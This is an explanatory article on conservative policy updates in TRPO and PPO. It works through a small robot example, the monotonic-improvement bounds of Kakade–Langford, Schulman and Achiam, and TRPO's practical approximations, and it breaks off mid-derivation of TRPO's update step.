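# Conservative policy updates in TRPO and PPO, and what remains of their improvement guarantee in language-model training

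## Why limit how far a policy changes in one update?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such algorithm, TRPO, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) followed with a simpler one, PPO. Both alternate between collecting a batch of experience with the current behaviour and improving the behaviour on that batch. They also limit how much the behaviour may change per batch. A theorem on when an update cannot lower performance motivates this limit. PPO has since become the de facto standard for fine-tuning large language models, according to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

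Each update needs a limit because a batch of experience describes only the behaviour that produced it. An example small enough to compute by hand best shows how much trouble this causes.

### States, actions and returns

A robot starts each episode in a hall. If it turns left, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it turns right, it earns nothing and enters a storeroom. There, turning left earns 4, turning right earns 0, and either turn ends the episode.

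The hall and the storeroom are the states; left and right are the actions. A policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state. Let the robot's first policy be a coin toss, with probability 0.5 for each turn in both rooms. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the 4 in the storeroom is worth 3.6 from the hall. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return J is the average return over the episodes that a policy produces:

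J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Under the coin toss, half the episodes return 1, a quarter return 3.6 and a quarter return 0, so J = 1.4.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state. The storeroom has value 2 and the hall 1.4. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, minus V(s). Turning right in the hall has an expected return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so its advantage is 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4. Turning left there has an advantage of −0.4. In the storeroom, the advantages are +2 for left and −2 for right.

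These numbers apply only to the coin-toss policy. If the robot always turned right in the storeroom, entering it would be worth nothing, and turning right in the hall would become a mistake.

How often the robot reaches each state depends on the policy as well. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues weight each state by its discounted visits:

ρ(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …

The hall gets weight 1, since every episode starts there, and the storeroom gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the robot turned right in the hall only one time in ten, the storeroom's weight would fall to 0.09. Some texts multiply these weights by 1 − γ to turn them into a probability distribution over states, counting the finished episode as a state.

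### The policy gradient and its step size

A practical policy has adjustable parameters, θ, and learning means changing them. Suppose the robot has just one parameter, and turns right with probability

σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

in both rooms, as if it could not tell them apart. This is a logistic policy; θ = 0 gives the coin toss. A neural network has far more parameters, but it too uses the same ones in many states, so that a change made for the sake of one state alters behaviour in others.

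The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, showed how to write it in a form that a program can estimate from experience with the help of an approximate advantage function. In the version that Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6*, of Stanford's reinforcement learning course, gives, it is

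∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each term pushes up the log-probability of an action in proportion to its advantage, and pushes it down if the advantage is negative. For the robot at θ = 0, the hall contributes +0.20, because turning right is slightly better there. The storeroom contributes −1 times its weight of 0.45. The sum is −0.25: turn right less often. The update is then

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

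where η is the step size.

In this example, if p is the probability of turning right, the expected return is J = (1 − p)(1 + 3.6p). It starts at 1.40 for p = 0.5 and peaks at 1.47 when p is about 0.36. A step size of roughly 2.3 would reach that peak. Beyond a step size of about 5, p drops below 0.22 and the new policy is worse than the old one. Moving θ to −2 gives p = 0.12 and J = 1.26.

The gradient here was exact and pointed in the right direction, so the loss comes only from the size of the step. The gradient is the slope of J at the old policy, so it depends on how often that policy visits each state. Turning right less often improves the robot's choice in the storeroom, and the gradient multiplies that improvement by 0.45, the storeroom's weight under the old policy. But the same change also makes the robot enter the storeroom less often, and at p = 0.12 the storeroom's weight is only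 0.11.

Repeated overshooting can drive a policy's success rate toward zero. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, studied training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They constructed a problem in which every update points in a direction of improvement, yet a constant step size above a certain threshold makes the success rate fall at every update and converge to zero. This proves that such a collapse can happen, but does not show how often it does. Their language-model experiments tracked the link between well-aimed updates and rising accuracy, and did not test the collapse.

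### Bad policies collect bad data

In supervised learning, a model imitates a fixed set of correct examples, so a bad update doesn't change the data and the next update can correct it. Fragkiadaki (2020), in the Carnegie Mellon University lecture *Natural Policy Gradients*, points out that this is not true in reinforcement learning, where too large an update produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch of data, and training has to recover using that batch.

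Suppose an oversized step sends the robot's θ to −6, so that it turns right in only about one episode in 400. A batch of 100 episodes then has a 78 per cent chance of containing no visit to the storeroom. When that happens, every episode returns 1, no action looks better than any other, and the estimated gradient is zero. The exact gradient does point back towards the storeroom, but it is only about a fortieth of its original size. The robot's average return therefore stays near 1.01 for a long time.

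Fragkiadaki's slides describe the outcome as a collapse without recovery. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) supports a weaker claim. Its experiments use a world like the robot's, where reaching a nearby goal gives a reward of 1, reaching a distant one gives 10, and each step subtracts 0.01. The researchers ran REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, with 800 step sizes drawn at random between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴. Learning was slower below the best step size but still likely to succeed. As step sizes increased beyond it, training times rose quickly and the chance of finding a near-optimal policy fell.

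The policies in the failed runs had all become nearly deterministic early on and had stopped trying alternatives. Successful runs also had sudden drops in return, but a policy that stayed random enough could recover from a step that was too long. PPO showed the same cliff in the same environment. The lasting harm of a large step therefore comes more from the experience the new policy no longer gathers than from the immediate loss of return.

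Large steps are still attractive because experience is hard to collect. Brunskill notes that the basic policy gradient method discards each batch after one gradient step, since the formula holds only for data from the current policy. Taking many steps on the same batch would extract more from it, but each step moves the policy further from the one that generated the data.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the basic objective often lead to "destructively large policy updates". They also trained simulated robots on seven tasks, with several passes over each batch and no limit on how far the policy could change. The average score was −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was negative because one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, ended far worse than its random starting point, so the figure does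 not mean that every task failed. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the aim of both TRPO and PPO as taking the biggest possible improvement step with the available data without accidentally causing a collapse.

### Equal steps in parameters are unequal steps in policy

Capping the change in θ works badly because the same change in θ can have very different effects on the policy's behaviour. In the logistic policy, adding 2 to θ moves the probability of turning right from 0.50 to 0.88 when θ starts at 0, but only from 0.9975 to 0.9997 when θ starts at 6. The first change in probability is nearly 180 times the second. A cap tight enough to prevent large changes in behaviour near θ = 0 would therefore leave the policy almost stationary near θ = 6.

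Optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam help a little by dividing each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which makes the steps more uniform from problem to problem. But they still regulate only the steps in parameters, and Jordan and colleagues found the same cliff with RMSprop as without it. A limit that means the same thing throughout training has to apply to the action probabilities.

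### Measuring the change in the policy

Take one state, and suppose an update changes the robot's probabilities there from 0.8 left and 0.2 right to 0.6 left and 0.4 right.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Absolute difference | Probability ratio | Distance of ratio from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

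**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σₐ | π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s) |

In this example, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. We halve the sum because it includes each shift in probability twice, once as a gain for one action and once as a loss for another. The result is the amount of probability that has moved. It ranges from 0 (identical policies) to 1 (policies with no action in common). Each state has its own distance, and alpha is the largest one over all states.

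**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of the old probability over the new one, with the old policy choosing the actions:

KL(old‖new) = Σₐ π_old(a | s) ln[ π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s) ]

For the pair in the table, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, since swapping the old and new policies gives 0.105. It grows without bound as the new policy's probability of an action approaches zero, if the old policy took that action at all, however rarely.

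Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV² ≤ ½ KL

In the example, 0.04 is indeed below 0.046. The KL divergence alone therefore shows that the total variation distance is at most √0.046, or about 0.21, close to the true value of 0.2. The TRPO paper uses a weaker inequality, TV² ≤ KL, which gives a bound of 0.30. Under either inequality, a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse does not hold.

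**The probability ratio** is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's:

r(a) = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

A ratio of 1 means no change. Unlike the other two measures, the ratio is defined for a single action, so a program can compute it for each action in the batch without considering actions the old policy did not take.

The ratio and the total variation distance are nevertheless closely related. Multiply and divide each term of the total variation sum by the old probability, and the sum becomes an average over the old policy's own actions:

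TV = ½ Σₐ π_old(a | s) | r(a) − 1 | = ½ E[ | r(a) − 1 | ]

The values in the table confirm the identity, since ½ × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.00) = 0.2. The step requires the old policy to give some probability to every action that the new one might take, as logistic policies always do. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, proved the same identity for the average over all states that the old policy visits, and used it to connect PPO's limit on ratios with total variation. The distance can therefore be estimated from old data, but only by averaging over many sampled actions. A single action would give an estimate of 0.125 if the robot turned left and 0.5 if it turned right.

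For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the list of probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, and the reward typically comes once, when the answer is complete.

None of these measures determines how much change is too much. The slope is reliable for a sufficiently small step, but, as Schulman and colleagues observe in the TRPO paper, this does not establish how large the step can be. Suk and Duan prove convergence below a threshold, but their threshold limits the step in the parameters, and it shifts with the strength of the learning signal during training. The remaining question is whether we can compute, from the old policy's data, an amount of change in the policy itself that provably cannot lower the expected return.

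## When is an update guaranteed not to lower performance?

An update cannot lower the expected return if its gain, as estimated from old data, exceeds the largest possible error in that estimate. Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) bounded this error for updates that mix two policies. Schulman and colleagues' TRPO paper extended the bound to any pair of policies. Both results start from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns.

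### The exact difference in return

Let π_old be the policy that produced the data and π_new a policy that might replace it. The performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford proved as a lemma, is

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = E_new[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The advantages A are computed for the old policy, and E_new is an average over episodes that the new policy generates. The discounted advantages along such an episode add up, on average, to the change in return.

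The proof starts from the definition of an action's advantage, which is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, s′ the next state and V the value under the old policy. In the discounted sum of these terms along an episode, the value of every state after the first cancels, because it appears with a plus sign at the step into the state and a minus sign at the step out of it. This leaves the discounted rewards minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state. Over the new policy's episodes, the discounted rewards average J(π_new). The average of V(s₀) is J(π_old), because the choice of policy does not affect where episodes start.

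We can check this with the robot from the previous section. Its old policy chooses each turn by coin toss and has an expected return of 1.4. An episode in which it turns right in the hall and left in the storeroom returns 3.6. The advantages of the two turns are +0.4 and +2, so their discounted sum is 0.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, which equals 3.6 − 1.4.

Grouping the same sum by state instead of by time gives

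J(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Ā(s), where Ā(s) = Σₐ π_new(a | s) A(s, a)

Here ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s, and Ā(s) is the new policy's expected advantage there. If Ā(s) is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall. Policy iteration, which picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, relies on this fact. It would make the robot turn right in the hall and left in the storeroom, for a return of 3.6.

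The logistic robot cannot do this, because a single parameter sets its behaviour in both rooms. Turning left more often helps in the storeroom but makes Ā negative in the hall. Schulman and colleagues add that errors in estimating advantages typically make some states with negative Ā unavoidable. Whether the return rises then depends on the weights ρ_new, which nobody knows before running the new policy.

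### A surrogate that uses the old policy's states

The surrogate objective replaces the unknown weights with the old policy's:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Ā(s)

Data from the old policy are enough to estimate the surrogate objective, which averages over the states that policy visits. Multiplying each sampled action's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions.

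At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient. The values agree because a policy's expected advantage over itself is zero in every state, so the sum is zero. The gradients agree because the product rule gives two terms for ρ_new(s)Ā(s). The first is the change in ρ_new times Ā(s), which is zero at the old policy. The second is ρ_old times the change in Ā(s), which is the only term in the surrogate's gradient. The shift in state visits therefore has no first-order effect on the return.

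It does have a second-order effect, which the robot makes visible. Let its probability of turning right fall from 0.5 to 0.5 − α in both rooms, so that α is the total variation distance between the policies. The expected advantage is then −0.8α in the hall and +4α in the storeroom. Weighting the storeroom by its old visits, 0.45, gives

L = 1.4 + α

while its new visits, 0.45 − 0.9α, give

J = 1.4 + α − 3.6α²

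The surrogate keeps rising until α = 0.5, where the robot always turns left. The surrogate predicts a return of 1.9 there, but the true return is 1. A guarantee needs a bound on the gap between the two formulas that does not require running the new policy.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted a safer alternative to policy iteration with approximate values. If the largest error in the value estimates is e, switching to the actions that look best can lower the value of a state by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e when γ = 0.99.

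Their method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. Given a candidate policy π′ that looks better on average, it forms the mixture

π_new(a | s) = (1 − w) π_old(a | s) + w π′(a | s)

At each step the candidate chooses the action with probability w, and the old policy chooses it otherwise. Since the old policy's expected advantage over itself is zero, the mixture's expected advantage in each state is w times the candidate's. Write G for the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and M for its largest expected advantage in any single state, ignoring signs. The bound is then

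J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ wG/(1 − γ) − 2γMw²/(1 − γ)²

Schulman and colleagues use this slightly weaker form. The original has (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − w)) in the last denominator. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state problem attains the original bound for every w, though they don't print the example. A sharper bound would therefore need more information about the problem.

The gain grows in proportion to w and the penalty in proportion to w², so whenever G is positive, a small enough w guarantees an improvement. The candidate's actions may be bad in some states, as long as they are good on average.

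In each round, the full algorithm obtains a candidate policy and estimates its average advantage from sampled episodes. If the estimate is too small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it mixes the candidate into the current policy with a weight calculated from the bound. Kakade and Langford proved that, with high probability, every update improves the policy and the algorithm stops within 72R²/τ² updates. Rewards and values both range from 0 to R, and τ is the remaining advantage that the algorithm tolerates. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 updates.

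The guarantee holds only if the algorithm can start episodes from a distribution its designer chooses. This distribution should preferably be broad, so that the data include states the current policy seldom reaches. The average return from these starting points provably rises, but the return from the task's real starting point may not rise at every update.

### The bound for any two policies

A mixture is awkward for neural networks, because averaging the action probabilities of two networks does not produce a third network of the same kind. Theorem 1 of the TRPO paper removes the restriction. Let α again be the largest total variation distance over states, and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then for any old and new policy,

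J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4γA_max α²/(1 − γ)²

The proof uses coupling, a way of making two random choices agree as often as possible. Suppose the old policy turns left with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.6. Both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each turns left if the number is below its own probability. They then disagree only when the number lies between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens with probability 0.2, the total variation distance between them. Any two distributions can be coupled so that their probability of disagreement equals their total variation distance. If both policies also face the same random events in the environment, they follow the same path until they first disagree, and at each step they disagree with probability at most α.

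This fact enters the proof twice. In any one state, the old policy's expected advantage is zero, so the new policy's can differ from zero only through disagreements. A disagreement swaps one action for another, whose advantages differ by at most 2A_max. Hence

| Ā(s) | ≤ 2αA_max

Now compare the states that the two policies have reached at time t. If they have agreed at every earlier step, they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error at that step. The probability of at least one earlier disagreement is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. If one has occurred, the policies may be in quite different states, where their values of Ā differ by at most 4αA_max. The total error is therefore at most

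Σₜ γᵗ · 4αA_max · (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) ≤ 4γA_max α²/(1 − γ)²

where the last step uses 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ ≤ tα and Σₜ tγᵗ = γ/(1 − γ)².

The surrogate therefore accounts correctly for the first disagreement between the policies in an episode and can be wrong only about later ones. An error requires two disagreements, one that sends the policies to different states and another that changes the expected advantage there, and each contributes a factor of α. The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) also enters the bound twice, because the surrogate can misestimate the advantage at about 1/(1 − γ) steps and the policies can diverge at about as many earlier steps. Schulman and colleagues get the same constant in a second proof, which expands the effect of a policy change as a matrix series.

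In the robot example, the two policies choose different turns in the hall with probability α. When they do, the old policy turns right into the storeroom, while the new one turns left and ends the episode. The surrogate still counts the storeroom's expected advantage of 4α, discounted by 0.9, toward the new policy. The error is therefore 0.9 × α × 4α = 3.6α², which equals the gap between the two formulas above.

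For the same robot, with A_max = 2 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's penalty is 720α², or 200 times the true error. A factor of 100 arises because the theorem allows for endless episodes, while the robot can lose advantage only at its second step. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the theorem allows for the new policy reaching a state as bad as the missed state was good, whereas the robot's episode ends.

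### From a lower bound to monotonic improvement

A lower bound turns into a training procedure through a minorize-maximize argument. The TRPO paper first restates the penalty in terms of KL divergence, using TV² ≤ KL. For the i-th policy πᵢ, define

Bᵢ(π) = L(π) − C · max KL(πᵢ‖π), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

where the maximum is over states, and L is the surrogate built from πᵢ. This function minorizes the return, meaning that it never exceeds J(π) and touches it at π = πᵢ, where the divergence is zero and the surrogate is exact. Now choose πᵢ₊₁ to maximize Bᵢ. It follows that

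J(πᵢ₊₁) ≥ Bᵢ(πᵢ₊₁) ≥ Bᵢ(πᵢ) = J(πᵢ)

The first inequality is the theorem, and the second holds because πᵢ was one of the available choices. Repeating the procedure therefore produces returns that never fall. The maximization need not be perfect, because any policy that does not lower Bᵢ preserves the guarantee. Even an algorithm that never changes its policy satisfies it. The guarantee does not determine how fast returns improve, which depends on how large a step the penalty allows.

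### The size of a guaranteed step

Take γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, and suppose that a candidate policy has an average advantage of 0.1 over the states that the old policy visits. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, returns can reach 100. Mix the candidate in with weight w. The largest total variation distance α is at most w, and it is cautious to take the two as equal. The surrogate gain is then 0.1α/(1 − 0.99) = 10α, and the penalty is 4 × 0.99 × α²/0.01² = 39,600α². The certified gain is

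10α − 39,600α²

The guaranteed improvement is positive only while α is below about 0.00025, so the new policy may choose differently from the old one in at most about one of every 4,000 decisions. The guarantee peaks at about 0.0006, when α is half that limit. At that rate, raising the return by one point out of 100 would take some 1,600 updates. A trainer could not detect the effect of one update in practice. If returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, estimating a policy's average return to within a standard error of 0.0006 would take more than 250 million episodes.

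The penalty also rises steeply with the horizon. Its coefficient is 39,600 at γ = 0.99, about 4 million at γ = 0.999, and infinite at γ = 1, so training on generated text without discounting needs a bound based on the number of tokens instead.

These figures describe what the theorem can guarantee, but larger steps often help in practice. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, says that conservative policy iteration is very slow with its proven step size, and that a fixed mixture weight such as 0.1 works well. That weight is about 400 times the largest distance with a guarantee in the example. Schulman and colleagues observe that steps with the theoretical penalty would be very small, so TRPO limits the divergence directly instead.

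### What the theorem takes as known

The theorem uses exact quantities that a program learning from samples does not have. The surrogate is an exactly weighted average over all the states the old policy can visit. The distance α is a maximum over all states, including those no batch has contained, and A_max is a maximum over all states and actions. The advantages must also be correct.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows how errors in estimated advantages weaken the guarantee. Let c(s) be the largest error in the estimates for any action in state s. Besides the usual penalty, the bound loses up to 2c(s) times the total variation distance between the old and new policies in each state. This extra term is proportional to the distance, not its square, so a smaller step does not make it negligible relative to the estimated improvement.

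Suppose the average advantage of 0.1 in the example is an estimate. It contributes 0.1α to the gain per unit of visits, while the possible error is 2cα. If c is 0.05 everywhere, the two are equal, and no step, however small, is guaranteed not to lower performance, even though an error of 0.05 is small when A_max is 1. The worst case requires the errors to line up with the change in policy. An optimizer makes some alignment likely because it shifts probability towards actions with high estimated advantages, including some that are overestimated.

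Kakade and Langford avoid part of this problem by estimating only one number, the candidate's average advantage, directly from sampled returns. Errors in individual states can then cancel out. But their method needs fresh episodes for every candidate, and an optimizer training a neural network considers a new candidate at every gradient step.

### Replacing a maximum with an average

As Achiam points out, a program cannot compute the maximum over states when the full set of states is unknown, and the maximum may be needlessly strict in a large state space. A large policy change in a single rare state makes α large, even if that state hardly affects the return.

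Achiam therefore derived a bound with an average distance, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed it further. Let TV_avg be the average total variation distance over the states that the old policy visits, and M_new the largest value of |Ā(s)| in any state. Then

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2γM_new TV_avg/(1 − γ)²

The proof compares the two policies' distributions over states instead of following pairs of episodes. The surrogate's only error comes from using the old policy's distribution in place of the new one's, so the error is at most M_new/(1 − γ) times the total absolute difference between the two distributions. A lemma shows that this difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times TV_avg. The average can be taken over the old policy's states because the new policy must first depart from the old one's path in a state that the old policy also reaches.

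The average bound allows a much larger change in a rarely visited state. Suppose a state accounts for one visit in a thousand, and the old policy chooses there between two equally likely actions with advantages of +1 and −1. The new policy shifts probability α towards the better action and changes nothing elsewhere, again with γ = 0.99. The surrogate gain is 0.2α. Under TRPO's theorem the penalty is 39,600α², so the guarantee holds up to α = 0.000005. Under the average bound the penalty is 39.6α², so the guarantee holds up to α = 0.005, a thousand times as far. The improvement is smaller for states that the old policy visits often. For the robot, the permitted change grows about sevenfold, from 0.0014 to 0.0096, mainly because most visits come after the episode has finished, where the policies do not differ.

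With this bound in hand, the different constants in the literature fall into place.

| Version | New policies covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Mixtures with weight w | 2γMw² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − w))] |
| Schulman and colleagues, total variation | Any | 4γA_max α² / (1 − γ)² |
| Schulman and colleagues, KL divergence | Any | 4γA_max max KL / (1 − γ)² |
| Achiam and colleagues | Any | 2γM_new TV_avg / (1 − γ)² |

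For a mixture, M_new equals wM and TV_avg is at most w, which gives the simplified bound for conservative policy iteration, with a constant of 2. For an arbitrary policy, M_new is at most 2αA_max and TV_avg is at most α, which gives TRPO's bound, with a constant of 4. Using Pinsker's inequality instead of the weaker TV² ≤ KL to derive the KL version would lower its constant to 2.

The numerical examples above use the total variation version with the constant 4, but the simplified mixture bound can give a larger certified gain. If the candidate with an average advantage of 0.1 had exactly that expected advantage in every state, M would be 0.1 and the mixture bound's penalty would be 1,980w². The best certified gain would then be 0.013 instead of 0.0006, still very small compared with a return of 100.

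The average bound still contains a maximum over all states, M_new, which is hard to optimize because it depends on the new policy. The algorithm that Achiam proposed replaces M_new with the constant A_max, which undoes the benefit of the average bound. Shifting probability TV in a state can raise the expected advantage there by at most 2A_max TV, while the penalty on the same scale becomes 2γA_max TV/(1 − γ). Once γ reaches 0.5, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain, so the best certified choice is to leave the policy unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible gain. The paper reports no experiments that would have exposed the problem.

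A limit on the average distance can still cap the damage from an update. If the average KL divergence is at most δ and the surrogate does not fall, Achiam and colleagues show that the return can drop by no more than

√(2δ) γM_new/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this cap on the possible loss is about 1,400 times M_new. If returns range from 0 to 100, the cap rules out some losses only when the new policy's expected advantage stays below 0.07 in every state. Even then, it does not guarantee improvement.

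### Conservative policy iteration with approximate policies and values

Two papers from 2025 examine how much of conservative policy iteration's improvement guarantee still holds when function approximators, such as neural networks, represent the policy or its values.

Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) show in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the method is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves part of the way towards the point that is best under a linear approximation of the objective. Under the usual Frank–Wolfe analysis, the mixture weights should shrink roughly as 1/k at update k, instead of being chosen to maximize the certified gain. With these weights, the distance from the best available policy after K updates falls as 1/K rather than 1/√K.

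The result requires variational gradient dominance, which means that if a policy is far from the best in its class, some other policy in the class must look substantially better to first order. A number ν measures how well this holds, and smaller values are better. The researchers estimated ν while training on two simple control tasks and two small video games. It stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged, although those runs used a different algorithm from the one in their paper.

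For ν = 1, the recommended weights begin at 2/3 and 1/2, which are thousands of times larger than the certified step in the earlier example. The theorem limits the distance from the best policy after K updates but allows the return to fall along the way. Its constants are also large. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the main term of the bound is 24 million divided by K, which falls below the full range of possible returns only after 240,000 updates.

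Memory is a separate obstacle, because the mixture after K updates contains every candidate and a program would have to store a network for each. Sherman and colleagues propose a variant that trains one new network to imitate each mixture and then discards the old ones. It needs at most two networks at a time, but its error falls more slowly, as 1/K^(2/3), plus terms for the imperfect fits.

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration rely on accurate values for essentially every state and action, and often fail under function approximation. This applies to versions that compute advantages from a fitted value function, but it is too strong for the original algorithm, which estimates the candidate policy's average advantage from sampled returns and tolerates errors in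 individual states.

Their remedy is to fit value estimates that are guaranteed not to exceed the true values. They accept an estimate only if, for every state and action, it is no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Repeatedly replacing the estimate with that sum never lowers it and converges to the true value, so the original estimate must be at or below the true value. Each new estimate must also be at least as high as the previous one. They then use a version of the performance difference identity for such estimates to derive a mixture weight for which the new policy's true value is at least the old policy's estimated value plus a computable margin.

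The theorem guarantees that the certified estimate, a lower bound on the policy's return, never drops. This is weaker than monotonic improvement in the return itself. If a policy's return is 1.4 and its certified estimate is 1.2, the next policy's return could be 1.3 without violating the theorem. The method can also stop making progress when the function approximator cannot represent a higher estimate that meets the constraint. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as a trade-off for reliability.

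Their experiments support the cautious estimates more clearly than the cautious updates. In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, run over 100 random seeds, the estimates from ordinary conservative policy iteration tracked the true returns closely, but the policies it found were weaker. Combining the low estimates with full greedy steps gave the best average result. Combining them with mixture updates was competitive but varied more between runs. For simulated robots with neural networks, the researchers could enforce the constraint only through a penalty in the training loss, and the estimates sometimes exceeded the measured returns early in training. Those tests covered five tasks and compared the method with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, but not with TRPO or PPO.

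## How does TRPO put the guarantee into practice?

TRPO keeps the theorem's surrogate objective and still limits the divergence between the old and new policies, but it gives up the certified step size, the maximum over states and the exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge all three departures, each of which weakens the guarantee in a different way.

### From a penalty to a constraint

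The theorem's penalty on the KL divergence permits only tiny steps. A smaller penalty coefficient would allow larger ones, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. They replaced the penalty with a limit:

maximize L(π_new) subject to max KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ

The policies within the limit form the trust region, and δ sets its size. The trainer now chooses how far the policy may move, instead of choosing a penalty on movement and finding out afterwards how far the policy moved.

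Inside the region, however, TRPO maximizes the surrogate without accounting for its error. Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. By Pinsker's inequality, this limit permits a total variation distance of up to 0.07, so the new policy may choose differently in up to 7 of every 100 decisions. The certified step in the previous section's example allowed about one in 4,000. With the same γ of 0.99 and A_max of 1, a distance of 0.07 can raise the surrogate by at most 14, while the theorem's penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that a full step of this size improves the policy, even if every advantage is known exactly.

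### From the maximum to an average

Limiting the maximum divergence would require a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical in a large problem, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues called this a heuristic. The later bound by Achiam and colleagues also uses an average distance, which gives the heuristic some theoretical support.

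The average divergence can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in rarely visited states. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand and the policy changes nowhere else, the divergence there can reach 10 before the average reaches 0.01. TRPO keeps the mean divergence within its limit, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that this does not enforce the limit on maximum divergence that the theory requires.

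Schulman and colleagues could compare limits on the maximum and the average KL divergence only on cart-pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, because the maximum was intractable on their other problems. Learning was somewhat slower with the limit on the maximum, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence about neural networks, because the cart-pole policy was linear and had six parameters. Such a policy can hardly change much in one rare state without changing elsewhere.

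### From exact advantages to samples

TRPO estimates the surrogate from a batch of states and actions. For each sampled action, it multiplies the probability ratio by an estimate of the return that follows the action, then averages the products. Using the return instead of the advantage changes the exact surrogate only by a constant, because a state's value does not depend on the action the new policy picks there.

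Schulman and colleagues tried two ways of estimating these returns. The single-path method runs the old policy and adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. The vine method also resets the simulator to some of the visited states, tries several actions in each, and runs a short continuation after each action. All continuations from a state use the same random numbers, so their differences are due more to the actions than to chance. The vine estimates are much less noisy for the same number of sampled actions, but they need many more simulated steps. They also need a simulator that can restore earlier states, so a physical robot can use only the single-path method.

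The single-path batch also weights every visited state equally, whereas the theorem discounts later visits. In an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the last 500 steps supply half the samples but would carry less than 1 per cent of the weight under the theorem.

Finally, TRPO's theory does not account for errors in the estimated advantages. Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's arguments would cover these errors, but they omit those arguments for simplicity. As the previous section showed, such errors can cancel a guaranteed gain at any step size.

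### One full update

After these changes, the problem is to maximize the estimated surrogate while keeping the estimated average KL divergence at or below δ. TRPO solves it approximately, using simple models of both functions near the old parameters.

Let d be the change in the parameters and g the gradient of the surrogate at the old policy. The model of the surrogate is linear:

L(θ_old + d) ≈ L(θ_old) + gᵀd

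A linear model of the KL divergence would be useless, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the old policy and its slope there is zero. Its leading term is quadratic:

average KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

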